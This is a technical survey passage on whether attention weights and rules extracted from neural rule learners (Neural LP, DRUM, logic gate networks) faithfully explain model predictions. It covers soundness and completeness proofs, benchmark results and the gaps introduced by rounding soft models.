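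Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the search. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand and searched separately for each text. In a real classifier, a trained part of the network computes the weights. The average film review in the data has 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so the search was likely to succeed. Nobody had shown that one trained network could produce the alternative weights for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that alternatives do not make the original weights false, since people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation".

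Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One was to make all the weights equal and retrain the classifier. This hardly affected performance on two news tasks, so they dropped those tasks, since weights that a classifier does not need cannot explain its predictions. Another test was to train eight more classifiers from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking.

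The third test was a fairer version of the search. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network, the adversary, to minimise

D − λK

where D is the difference between its predictions and those of the original network, K measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training favours different weights. On four tasks, they found adversaries whose weights differed from the original by 0.41 to 0.51 on average, out of a possible 0.69, and whose performance stayed within 0.01 of the original's. The alternatives were less extreme than those from the search on single texts, but they existed.

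For the last test, they trained a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation and gave it weights from various sources. The table shows F1 scores, which measure accuracy on the positive class, with 1 being perfect. The adversaries in the last row had weights still further from the original, at a distance of 0.58 to 0.65.

| Classifier and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
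|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the original | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

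The simple classifier did better with the original network's weights than with weights it had learned itself, and on three of the four tasks it did much worse with the adversary's weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not establish that the original network relied on those words in proportion to their weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that their adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a prediction from attention.

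### Attention research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much attention explains. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), which applies attention to physics, describes a consensus that attention maps provide at least one explanation of how a model works. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead emphasises that very different weights can produce nearly the same output. Both are compatible with the 2019 results.

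Many researchers now treat attention as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing the model or its input. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, present this as the outcome of the dispute. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a court case. The paper sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but still checks the system's attention by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

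Modern language models have many attention heads, each with its own weights, and averaging the weights across heads is an unreliable guide to which words influence a response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, removed random parts of many texts, measured how the probability of the model's response changed, and used the results to learn how much to rely on each head. The combined weights then identified influential passages in new texts about as well as methods that need many removals for every text. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but this method needed interventions on the text to learn which heads to rely on.

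Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights themselves by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. This raised the attention on them by 16 to 24 per cent. Two of the models performed about as well as before, one showed gains and losses that cancelled out, and one got somewhat worse in a test with only two runs. The result resembles that of Jain and Wallace, but Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only for nearby words, while they looked for its effects over longer distances.

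*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also incorporates Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights set by hand into its definition of a faithful explanation. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for the altered states that those interventions produce. Jain and Wallace's search would not count as a test, because training had not prepared their classifier for weights set by hand.

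### How far the objection carries over to rules

None of these experiments involved rule networks, but the arithmetic is the same. In the apple example, "green and round" has a weight of 0.3 and "round and has a stem" has a weight of 0.1. If we swap these weights, the output for a green apple with a stem is still 0.4, because both rules hold. For a red brick, no rule holds, so the output is 0 whatever the weights are. Many other sets of weights would also give these outputs.

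The main difference is what the weights apply to. In a recurrent classifier, the weight labelled "waste" applies to the vector at that word's position, which may contain information from the whole review, while the truth degree of "green and round" depends only on the truth degrees of "green" and "round". Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much better with other measures when each vector depended on a single word, which suggests that this difference matters. The trouble with attention therefore seems to come less from softmax than from the vectors. In the brick example, people can still see exactly why the output is 0, even though the weights made no difference.

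Using the same weights for every input also helps, as Neural LP does for every company. With fixed weights, the swap that left the output unchanged for the apple with a stem lowers the output for a green apple without a stem from 0.3 to 0.1. A selector could use the swapped weights for the apple with a stem and the original weights for the other, and neither output would change. But the selector has to produce all its weights with a single trained network, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries did. Their experiments suggest that this restricts the alternative weights without eliminating them.

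Rule learners and attention researchers both multiply softmax weights. Researchers often trace influence through several layers of a language model by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, a technique known as attention rollout. Neural LP's rule confidences are also products of softmax weights, and *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) multiplies softmax weights across layers to find the conditions of each rule. A language model also transforms the vectors between attention steps, and the product leaves those transformations out. Neural LP has no such transformations, so the product of its weights is exactly a rule's coefficient in the score.

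Readable rules are a weaker answer to the sceptic when ordinary neural networks supply the rule weights or the truth degrees. The selector receives the whole photograph, so it might give "green and round" a weight of 0.8 because of the background. The network that outputs 0.9 for "green" might respond to leaves as well as to the colour of the fruit. The mixing of information that makes a word's vector hard to interpret can also occur in the networks that supply these numbers. The prototype term that Debot and colleagues add in training is a reason to expect sensible weights, but one would still have to check them.

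Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests would be easy to adapt to rule weights. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) compares existing rule learners and finds that their performance depends mainly on how they weight their rules. This suggests that the weights contribute to performance, though it is not the same as comparing learned weights with equal ones. The study did not measure whether training from a different random starting point produces the same rules. If a second run produced different rules with the same accuracy, each set might still describe its own network correctly, but the data would not require either set.

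### Transparency on condition

A third group accepts that rules can explain a network, provided someone has shown how the rules relate to it. The networks' builders argue that the networks execute the rules, but people often read an extracted list that omits the rules' confidences. Tena Cucala and colleagues complain that researchers often claim "without justification" that such a list explains the model, and then judge the list's quality by reading it.

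They require at least that the list of rules be sound, since otherwise they consider it unclear how far the rules explain the predictions. Ideally, the list would also be complete. They think this is achievable, and they altered Neural LP so that its extracted rules provably meet both conditions. Wang and colleagues, who extended the analysis to DRUM, think proof matters most where safety is at stake or the law requires an explanation. Researchers sometimes support their claims by showing that the rules and the model give similar answers on the data they tested, but only a proof of soundness and completeness covers every dataset.

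Rules may closely match a network's answers without explaining how it computes them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) discuss NeSyFOLD, a program that extracts rules from a trained image classifier. It reduces each of the classifier's internal pattern detectors to on or off and learns rules from the results, such as "bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink". Sawant and Krejčí warn that such rules often approximate the classifier's boundary between classes rather than describe how it decides. They consider the rules useful, but as an answer to a different question. Even for a soft rule network, a rounded or shortened list of rules may be only an approximation.

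A proof about the rules also does not cover the network that supplies their inputs. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that explanations from the symbolic part of a system are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural part produced the symbols. They would call such systems interpretable by design if the reasoning is simple enough to follow and the symbols have the same meaning for the network as for its users.

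They show how the second condition can fail with a network that reads three handwritten digits. Training requires only that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can meet this requirement by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. The rule of addition is correct, the network satisfies it, and anyone can follow the calculation, yet the network has not learned to tell digits apart. Marra and colleagues point out that any formal guarantee about such a system protects the user only if the symbols have their intended meaning.

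*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, a position paper by Xiaocong Yang (2026), gives rules a more modest role. It proposes that a model should have readable checkpoints inside its computation, and that changing the value at a checkpoint should change everything that depends on it. One example is NLProlog, a system that answers questions by constructing proofs. People can read each step of a proof, but not the neural scores the system uses within a step to measure similarity between phrases. Yang accepts this because making the whole model readable would limit what it can represent. In a system that handles refunds, a company could inspect and correct the amount before paying it, even if it could not explain every calculation that produced it.

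### Five questions that divide the views

The builders, the sceptics and those who demand proof agree on much of the mathematics. They disagree on five questions:

1. Do the extracted rules give the same answers as the network? Builders often rely on reading the rules and testing their accuracy, while Tena Cucala and colleagues want a proof that holds for every dataset.

2. What changes when the soft mixture is rounded to single rules? Several builders publish rounded rules as the model's reasoning. If the unrounded network depended on the mixture, the published rules may describe a different model.

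3. Does the rule decide the prediction, or the network that picks the rule? Debot and colleagues expect people to see from the chosen rule why the selector chose it. A sceptic would reply that the selector may in effect settle the answer first and then choose a rule that produces it.

4. Do named conditions and operations do what their names say? A concept called "green" may depend on more than colour, and a unit called AND may behave unlike AND when its inputs are uncertain. Builders often use labelled examples to give concepts their meaning, but Marra and colleagues treat shared meaning as something that can fail.

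5. Does a large weight mark a rule that matters? "Red and round" had the largest weight for the green apple and contributed nothing. Sadeghian and colleagues found that Neural LP gave high confidence to the rule that a person's brother is also that person's son, merely because it shared a condition with the top-ranked rule.

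## Do the extracted rules give the same answers as the network?

Researchers at the University of Oxford proved that the usual method of extracting rules from Neural LP and DRUM can guarantee that the network agrees with everything the listed rules derive. The rules may still miss some of the network's predictions, and for some networks no list of ordinary if-then rules could derive them all.

A list of rules gives yes-or-no answers, while Neural LP gives scores that only rank the answers. To compare them, Tena Cucala and colleagues add a prediction threshold, so that the network predicts any fact that scores above it. Rule extraction uses a separate cut-off on rule confidences.

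Multiplying out Neural LP's formula gives the score of a possible fact as a sum over all rules:

score = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃ + …

Here cᵣ is the total confidence of rule r, and nᵣ is the number of ways its conditions match the recorded facts. Wang and colleagues proved that DRUM's score has the same form, although the two systems calculate the confidences differently. An ordinary rule applies whenever nᵣ is at least 1, no matter how large it is.

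### Which cut-offs guarantee soundness

If the cut-off is at least as high as the prediction threshold, the extracted list is sound on every dataset, because the sum has no negative terms. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a listed rule has a confidence of 0.6, a single match adds 0.6 to the score and no other rule can lower it, so the network predicts whatever the rule derives.

With a lower cut-off, the guarantee fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.4 and a rule has a confidence of exactly 0.5, so it is included in the list. On a dataset where this rule matches once and no other rule matches, the listed rules derive a fact that the network does not predict, because the fact's score of 0.5 is not above the threshold. Wang and colleagues proved both results for DRUM as well.

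The theorem concerns raw confidences, but Yang and colleagues rescale theirs so that the top rule for each relation scores 1. In the Acme example, the four raw confidences were 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, which become 1, 0.67, 0.43 and 0.29. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore keeps the first two rules. But a single match of either rule adds only 0.42 or 0.28 to the network's score, which alone is not enough to reach a prediction threshold of 0.5. Applying a cut-off to the rescaled confidences can thus produce an unsound list even if the cut-off and the threshold are the same number.

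### Why the list can be incomplete

A list extracted with a high cut-off is sound but leaves out rules that affect the score. The network can reach its threshold by adding contributions that are each too small for their rule to be listed.

Some of these contributions come from different rules. In the Acme example, France received 0.42 from one rule and 0.12 from another, a total of 0.54. With the threshold and the cut-off both at 0.5, the network predicts that Acme has an office in France, but no rule is on the list. An ordinary rule could express this prediction: a company has an office in a country if it has an office in one of the country's cities and its founders started it in a city near the country. The usual extraction method doesn't find this rule because it produces only single chains of relations.

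The network can also reach the same rule by several routes. Neural LP can skip steps, so a three-step model can apply a one-relation rule at any of the three steps. The network adds the confidences of these routes, but the extraction method compares each one with the cut-off separately. If two routes to a rule have a confidence of 0.3 each, one match of the rule contributes 0.6. The rule would be sound at a threshold of 0.5, but the extraction method leaves it out. DRUM's extraction method has a similar flaw because it uses the best route instead of the sum for rules shorter than the maximum length.

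Better extraction could repair both of these gaps. The gap that no list of ordinary rules can close comes from counting matches. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove this with a small counterexample in abstract symbols, which is easier to follow with flights. Suppose the network has one rule, with a confidence of 0.5:

A city is well connected to another if it has a direct flight to a third city that has a direct flight to the other.

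The prediction threshold is 0.75. The first dataset contains direct flights from Oslo to Paris and from Paris to Tunis. The rule matches once, the score is 0.5, and the network does not predict that Oslo is well connected to Tunis. The second dataset also contains direct flights from Oslo to Rome and from Rome to Tunis. Now the rule matches twice, the score is 1.0, and the network makes the prediction.

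| Recorded flights | Matches | Score | Prediction at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo–Paris–Tunis | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Oslo–Paris–Tunis and Oslo–Rome–Tunis | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |

According to the theorem, no Datalog program is faithful to this network. Datalog is a standard language for if-then rules, and a program is a finite list of them. In the basic version, rules can combine conditions with AND but cannot contain "not" or require two things to be different.

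The proof assumes that a faithful list exists and derives a contradiction. On the second dataset, the list must derive that Oslo is well connected to Tunis, since the network predicts it. Suppose "Rome" is replaced with "Paris" throughout the dataset. Every rule that applied before still applies, because the facts it used are still there under their new names and a rule cannot require two cities to be different. So the list still derives that Oslo is well connected to Tunis. But the dataset now contains only the flights from Oslo to Paris and from Paris to Tunis. This is the first dataset, on which the network does not make that prediction, so the list is unsound, which contradicts the assumption.

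The argument also covers rules that mention a city such as Rome by name, because a finite list can name only finitely many cities and the proof uses one that the list does not name. Some of the counterexample's weights are exactly 0 or 1, values that softmax can only approach, but the result does not depend on these exact values. Both scores are 0.25 away from the threshold, so slightly different weights would give the same predictions.

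Wang and colleagues prove the same theorem for DRUM. In another of their examples, the network diagnoses a patient with flu only after contact with at least two people who have flu. A doctor who read the rule "diagnose flu after contact with a flu patient" would expect the diagnosis after one contact.

The theorem is consistent with the builders' claim that Neural LP computes its scores from its rules. Someone who has all the rules with their raw confidences, and who counts every match, can calculate each score exactly, though this is laborious because each relation can have thousands of rules. The rules and the network can give different answers when people drop the confidences and read the rules as ordinary if-then statements. The theorem shows only that some networks have no faithful list, so experiments are needed to measure how much a list misses in a trained network.

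### How much the lists miss in practice

Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP on 12 benchmarks, with rules of up to three relations. Four benchmarks come from Freebase, four from NELL (a knowledge base that a program compiled from web pages) and four from WordNet (a database of relations between words). They extracted the rules at nine thresholds, each time setting the cut-off equal to the threshold, which gives the longest list for which the theorem guarantees soundness. They then divided the number of facts that the rules derived from the test data by the number that the network predicted. Because the lists are sound, this ratio is the share of the network's predictions that the rules account for.

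They report that the rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the predictions on the Freebase and NELL benchmarks, and typically between 5 and 30 per cent on the WordNet benchmarks. In the detailed figures, the share depends strongly on the threshold.

| Threshold and cut-off | Range on the four Freebase benchmarks | Highest share on any of the 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.97–4.2% | 54% |
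| 0.01 | 0.089–0.21% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.051–0.14% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The results do not divide as neatly between the three sources of data as they do in the summary. At a threshold of 0.001, the rules derived between 9.9 and 54 per cent of the predictions on five of the eight benchmarks outside Freebase. Only four of those eight are from WordNet, so the rules derived at least 9.9 per cent on at least one NELL benchmark, far more than 3 per cent. The range of 5 to 30 per cent for WordNet also fits only the lower thresholds, because at 0.1 no benchmark exceeded 6.1 per cent. Even at the most favourable threshold, the rules failed to derive almost half of the predictions on the best benchmark and more than 95 per cent on every Freebase benchmark.

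Much of this loss comes from multiplying weights. In a three-step model, the confidence of a three-relation rule is the product of seven weights: three for the relations, three for the earlier results that the steps build on, and one for the result used in the final answer. If each weight is 0.5, the confidence is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, so the rule falls below a cut-off of 0.01. Tena Cucala and colleagues note that the weights are typically below 0.5, which explains why the number of extracted rules drops quickly from that cut-off onwards. A fourth step would add two more weights and lower the confidence to about 0.002.

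Even as each rule's confidence shrinks, the network can reach a high score by adding up many matches. A rule with a confidence of 0.008 that matches 100 times contributes 0.8. Lowering the cut-off alone would add such rules to the list, but they would then apply after a single match, so the list would no longer be sound.

Wang and colleagues also found little agreement between DRUM and its extracted rules on the same 12 benchmarks. With rules of up to two relations and thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, the rules derived at most 6.25 per cent of the network's predictions. On two Freebase benchmarks, they derived none at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.1. The shares in both studies include false predictions as well as true ones. This is the right test for an explanation of the network, because an explanation has to account for mistakes too, but it does not measure how useful the rules are for finding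 missing facts.

### Taking the best match instead of the sum

One remedy is to change the network so that its predictions fit ordinary rules. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced every sum in Neural LP's computation with a maximum and called the result max-Neural-LP. The score of a possible fact is now the confidence of the best matching rule, computed along that rule's best route. With the two flight connections, each connection gives 0.5, so the score stays at 0.5 and the network predicts nothing in either dataset.

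They had to replace all the sums with maxima, including those over relations and over earlier steps. Multiplying out the brackets to list the rules works with sums alone or with maxima alone, but generally not with a mixture, because the maximum of several sums is not the same as the sum of several maxima.

Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that Neural LP's original extraction method is faithful for the new network, provided the cut-off equals the prediction threshold. If the network predicts a fact, at least one matching rule has confidence above the threshold, so that rule is on the list. If a listed rule matches, its confidence alone puts the score above the threshold, so the network predicts the fact. Each prediction can therefore be explained by one rule and one match, which is simpler than a sum of many small contributions.

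The drawback is that the network can no longer combine evidence. In the Acme example, France's score falls from 0.54 to 0.42 because only the better of the two rules counts. Opening a second office in Paris raised France's score to 0.96 in the original network, but it makes no difference here.

This loss did little damage in the experiments. Tena Cucala and colleagues hid some of the facts in each test dataset and tested how well both networks could distinguish them from an equal number of false ones. The new network had a higher F1 score than Neural LP on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and on the twelfth it scored 16.1 out of 100 against 16.3. On one NELL benchmark, it scored 60.7 against 12.3, mainly because it found 53 per cent of the hidden facts instead of 7 per cent. Neither network scored above 17 on WordNet. Training times were similar.

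The best prediction threshold for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001, because a score can no longer build up from many matches. The cut-off for a faithful list of rules has to be equally low. Softmax limits the total confidence of all the rules for one relation to 1, but almost 100,000 rules could still have a confidence above 0.00001, so a faithful list can be far too long for anyone to read.

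### Rules that count

Another remedy is to leave the network alone and use more expressive rules. Wang and colleagues extend Datalog with conditions requiring two things to be different, and call the results multipath rules. The rule for the flight network becomes:

A city is well connected to another if two different cities each have a direct flight from the first and a direct flight to the second.

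Replacing "Rome" with "Paris" now stops the rule from applying, because it needs two different cities, so the impossibility proof does not carry over.

The number of matches can increase without limit as a dataset grows, but a multipath rule needs to count only enough of them to guarantee a prediction. For a rule with confidence c and a prediction threshold β, that is β/c rounded down, plus 1. At a threshold of 0.75, a rule with a confidence of 0.5 needs 2 matches, and one with a confidence of 0.1 needs 8. For a two-step rule, eight matches require 16 conditions, plus 28 more to ensure that no two of the eight intermediate entities are the same.

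Matches of different rules can also add up to exceed the threshold, for example one match of the first rule and three of the second. The extraction method therefore checks every combination of rules and match counts, and keeps those whose total exceeds the threshold. Wang and colleagues proved that the resulting list is faithful to any DRUM network. Extracting the rules doesn't change DRUM, so its accuracy stays the same.

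In practice, however, there are far too many combinations to check. The smallest WordNet benchmark has only nine relations. DRUM can follow each relation in either direction, which gives 18 possible steps, and therefore 18 chains of one step and 324 chains of two. Even if the method had to check only whether each of these 342 chains matches, there would be 2³⁴² combinations, a number with 103 digits.

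Wang and colleagues therefore offer a method for one fixed dataset. For each fact the network predicts, the method finds all the paths in the data between the two entities, counts how often each chain of relations occurs, and writes a rule that requires the same chains, with the counts capped as before. These rules are sound on every dataset, and on the given dataset they derive exactly what the network predicts. If facts are added to the dataset, the network may make predictions the rules do not cover, so the extraction may have to be repeated.

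This method took at most 21 seconds on 11 of the 12 benchmarks. It took about 170 seconds on the other, a NELL benchmark in which a few entities had so many links that the method had to handle over 1.5 million paths.

These rules are complete for the dataset but hard to read. Each one includes every chain that connects the two entities, even chains that add almost nothing to the score, so a long rule is more like a record of everything that supported one prediction than a general pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of conditions may make their rules difficult to interpret, and would like future methods to favour shorter rules.

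### Two restricted versions of DRUM

Wang and colleagues also tried restricting the network, as Tena Cucala and colleagues had done. DRUM adds up the results of several sub-models, so a maximum can replace a sum in two places.

In SMDRUM, each sub-model scores a possible fact by its best chain of relations, and the network adds these scores. The total doesn't depend on how many times a chain matches, but it can still combine evidence from different chains. Suppose that, when predicting citizenship, one sub-model gives 0.4 to "was born in" and another gives 0.4 to "lives in". With a threshold of 0.6, neither is enough alone, but together they reach 0.8. The faithful rule is therefore that a person is a citizen of a country if they were born there and live there.

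In MMDRUM, the network also takes the maximum over the sub-models. The score for citizenship is then at most 0.4, and the network cannot express the rule with both conditions. It can express only rules with a single chain of relations, the same kind that Yang and colleagues extract from Neural LP.

Wang and colleagues proved that a faithful list exists for both versions and gave a method for finding it. For SMDRUM, the method has to combine chains from all the sub-models. With three sub-models and three steps, it had not finished on the smallest Freebase benchmark after three hours. That benchmark has 180 relations, so each sub-model has about 47 million possible chains, and three sub-models have roughly 10²³ combinations for every relation the network predicts. Wang and colleagues then ran a shortened version that kept only the stronger chains, so the guarantee of completeness does not apply.

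For MMDRUM, the method is fast. It builds each chain one relation at a time, multiplying the weights as it goes. No weight is above 1, so adding relations cannot raise the product. Once the product falls below a cut-off, the method can drop the chain and all its extensions. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.01, extraction took less than ten seconds on each of the 12 benchmarks.

The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for networks with three sub-models and two steps. The first three rows are averages over four benchmarks. The last row is for a dataset of family relationships.

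| Data | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| WordNet | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
| Family | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

The restrictions barely lowered performance on Freebase. On NELL, nearly all of MMDRUM's loss came from one small benchmark, where it made no false predictions but found only 19 per cent of the hidden facts, while DRUM found 76 per cent. On the other three NELL benchmarks, the two scored within half a point of each other. On WordNet, using the maximum consistently lowered performance. All three versions found similar shares of the hidden facts there, but on one benchmark 43 per cent of MMDRUM's positive answers were wrong and none of DRUM's were. Adding up all the evidence may help DRUM reject false facts that one plausible chain would support.

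On the family data, the most restricted version did best, and being able to express more rules made the list both longer and worse. Wang and colleagues found many irrelevant conditions in the rules that only SMDRUM could express, which they take as a sign of overfitting, or learning accidents of the training data. One such rule concludes that A is B's sister if A has a sister who is also B's sister, and if A is the sister of someone whose brother is B. The second condition requires B to be male, which has no bearing on whether A is B's sister.

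Rules can be proven faithful to the network and still be false. One of MMDRUM's rules from Freebase is that the winner of an award for a film also produced it. This is often false, but a faithful list has to include it if the network predicts producers that way.

### Newer rule learners and graph networks

Some more recent rule learners also limit counting, without offering the same guarantee. In *GLIDR*, Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025) cite path counting as one reason it is hard to extract correct rules from Neural LP and DRUM. Their system can learn rules with branches and loops as well as chains. For each variable in a rule, it scores every entity from 0 to 1 on how well it fits all the conditions on that variable, taking the smallest value when several conditions apply. Since the scores cannot exceed 1, two paths count no more than one path when the rule is exact, with a single relation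 in each position.

During training, however, each position still holds a weighted mixture of relations. Johnson and colleagues extracted rules from this mixture with a heuristic. In each position, they kept the top relations until these held a quarter of the weight, and joined them with OR if there were several. The extracted rules placed the correct answer in the top ten 72.4 per cent of the time on family relationships, compared with 95.6 per cent for the trained system. The figures were 78.3 and 93.1 per cent on Aboriginal Australian kinship terms, and 87.0 and 95.2 per cent on medical terms. They tried several heuristics and found that none was best for all rules. Even for exact rules, the system's own inference can go wrong if the conditions form a loop, because it checks the conditions locally and may accept a combination that no choice of entities satisfies as a whole.

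ANDRE, the rule learner of Sharifi and colleagues, approximates the maximum. It combines rules with OR by taking a weighted average of their values, using softmax to give most of the weight to the largest. The average never exceeds the largest value, so scores cannot accumulate as they do in Neural LP. But the number of rules that hold still has a small effect. With three rules and a sharpness setting of 5, one rule at 0.8 and two at 0 give 0.77, while two rules at 0.8 and one at 0 give 0.79, so a threshold of 0.78 would separate the two cases. Sharifi and colleagues prove that their versions of AND and OR are closer to the true minimum and maximum than products are, but the proof for max-Neural-LP requires an exact maximum.

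The same questions arise for graph neural networks, which are common in knowledge-base prediction but have no rules built in. Such a network repeatedly computes numbers for each entity by combining the numbers of linked entities using learned weights. Unlike softmax weights, these can be negative, so a new fact can lower a score. The soundness proof for Neural LP therefore does not apply, because it relies on no rule subtracting from another's contribution.

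*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) tested networks that add up the numbers from neighbouring entities. The trained networks had no sound Datalog rules, even on benchmarks designed around simple logical patterns. Progressively tightening constraints on the weights after training increased the number of sound rules but reduced accuracy.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that average the numbers from neighbours instead of adding them. They allowed only weights of zero or more, which matched or improved accuracy on standard benchmarks. An average reflects proportions. For example, one of their networks predicts a property for an entity if at least half of its neighbours have it. No formula of first-order logic can express this condition, even though the logic includes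 "not", "all" and fixed counts such as "at least three". The kind of counting rule that works for DRUM therefore doesn't help here, because "at least half" has no fixed number to count up to.

Averaging also limits which rules can be sound. Suppose the rule that an entity is important if three of its neighbours are important is sound for the network. If an entity has three important neighbours and a million unimportant ones, the rule still applies, so the network must predict that the entity is important, although the average importance of its neighbours is close to 0. Morris and Horrocks prove that the network must then make the same prediction for any entity with at least one neighbour. For a large class of rules whose conclusions still hold when facts are added, every sound rule follows from simpler ones that mention only the entity's own properties and the kinds of links it has.

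These simpler rules are easy to check by running the network on a tiny dataset with a single entity that just meets the rule's conditions. If the network makes the rule's prediction, the rule is sound on every dataset. The simple rules do not cover all of the network's predictions, so Morris and Horrocks also define a richer set of rules that contains a sound explanation for every prediction. In networks that had performed well in tests, they found some sound rules that made no sense. Since the rules are sound, the problem is in what the networks learned, not in how the researchers extracted the rules.

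## What changes when the soft mixture is rounded to single rules?

Neural LP and DRUM add up contributions from thousands of rules, but someone who wants an explanation usually looks at the top one. To get a single rule, researchers round the model by keeping only the option with the highest weight for each choice. The resulting change in performance is the discretisation gap. If a network classifies 90 per cent of photographs correctly and its rounded version classifies 85 per cent correctly, the gap is 5 percentage points.

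The top rule can hold much less weight than its parts suggest. Suppose a network builds a rule from ten parts, chooses each part separately, and gives every top choice a weight of 0.9. The rule made of the ten top choices then has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of the total. Rules that differ from it in exactly one part hold another 39 per cent, and rules that differ in two or more parts hold the remaining 26 per cent. For the top rule to hold 90 per cent, each of its parts would need a weight of about 0.99.

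Suppose the ten parts are conditions joined by AND, and each has one alternative with a weight of 0.1. An input that meets all the top conditions and none of the alternatives satisfies the rounded rule but scores only 0.35 under the mixture. To score above 0.5, it would also have to meet at least four of the alternatives, which do not appear in the rounded rule.

Rules with ten parts are not unusual. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez, 2025) describes a classifier that makes two choices for each condition, a feature, such as temperature, and a label, such as "high". A rule with five conditions therefore has ten parts, and its weight is the product of the ten winning shares.

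### Measurements on logic gate networks

Much of the research on the gap concerns logic gate networks, which engineers build for fast, cheap hardware. Each unit takes two numbers from the previous layer and computes a softmax-weighted mixture of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and OR. After training, each unit keeps only the function with the largest weight, which leaves a circuit that works entirely with 0s and 1s. The units in the last layer are divided into one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most 1s. Every gate has a readable name, but nobody could follow hundreds of thousands of them, so these networks are useful for testing rounding but not readability.

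In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained standard networks with six layers of 64,000 units on several image datasets. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Images | Soft network | Rounded network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 52.04% | 50.72% | 1.31 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 23.86% | 23.10% | 0.76 |
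| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 91.43% | 91.04% | 0.38 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 90.37% | 90.00% | 0.36 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.33% | 98.16% | 0.17 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 97.14% | 97.00% | 0.14 |

These gaps are small, but Yousefi and colleagues found larger ones in deeper networks. They trained networks with 6 to 12 layers of 256,000 units on CIFAR-10, and with the standard method the gap grew with depth and took longer to close. After training, 49.81 per cent of the units had not settled on a function, meaning that their weights were about as evenly spread as those of untrained units. Most of these units were in the early layers. A different training method, which adds random noise and uses a single function for each unit during training, cut the gap by 98 per cent and left 0.00 per cent of the units unsettled.

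### Selection, computation and the best discrete network

Rounding changes both the function a unit applies and the numbers it receives. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, reports that Youngsung Kim separated these effects earlier the same year. The selection gap comes from replacing each mixture with its top function, and the computation gap from then evaluating that function on 0s and 1s.

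Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR, and its inputs are 0.8 and 0.7. The soft version of AND gives 0.56 and the soft version of OR gives 0.94, so the mixture gives about 0.71. Keeping only AND lowers the output to 0.56. If rounding the previous layer also changes the inputs to 1 and 1, the output rises to 1. These two changes partly cancel out, so the overall gap can be small even when the separate effects are larger.

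The computation gap disappears if the network's inputs are 0s and 1s, because the soft functions then agree with the ordinary ones. Yousefi and colleagues convert each image to 0s and 1s first, so their gaps come entirely from selection. Rule networks that work with uncertain concepts can still have a computation gap. If "red" and "round" are both 0.6, each rounds to true, but their product is 0.36, which rounds to false. The rounded rule therefore predicts "apple" and the soft rule does not, even if the rule has a weight of 1.

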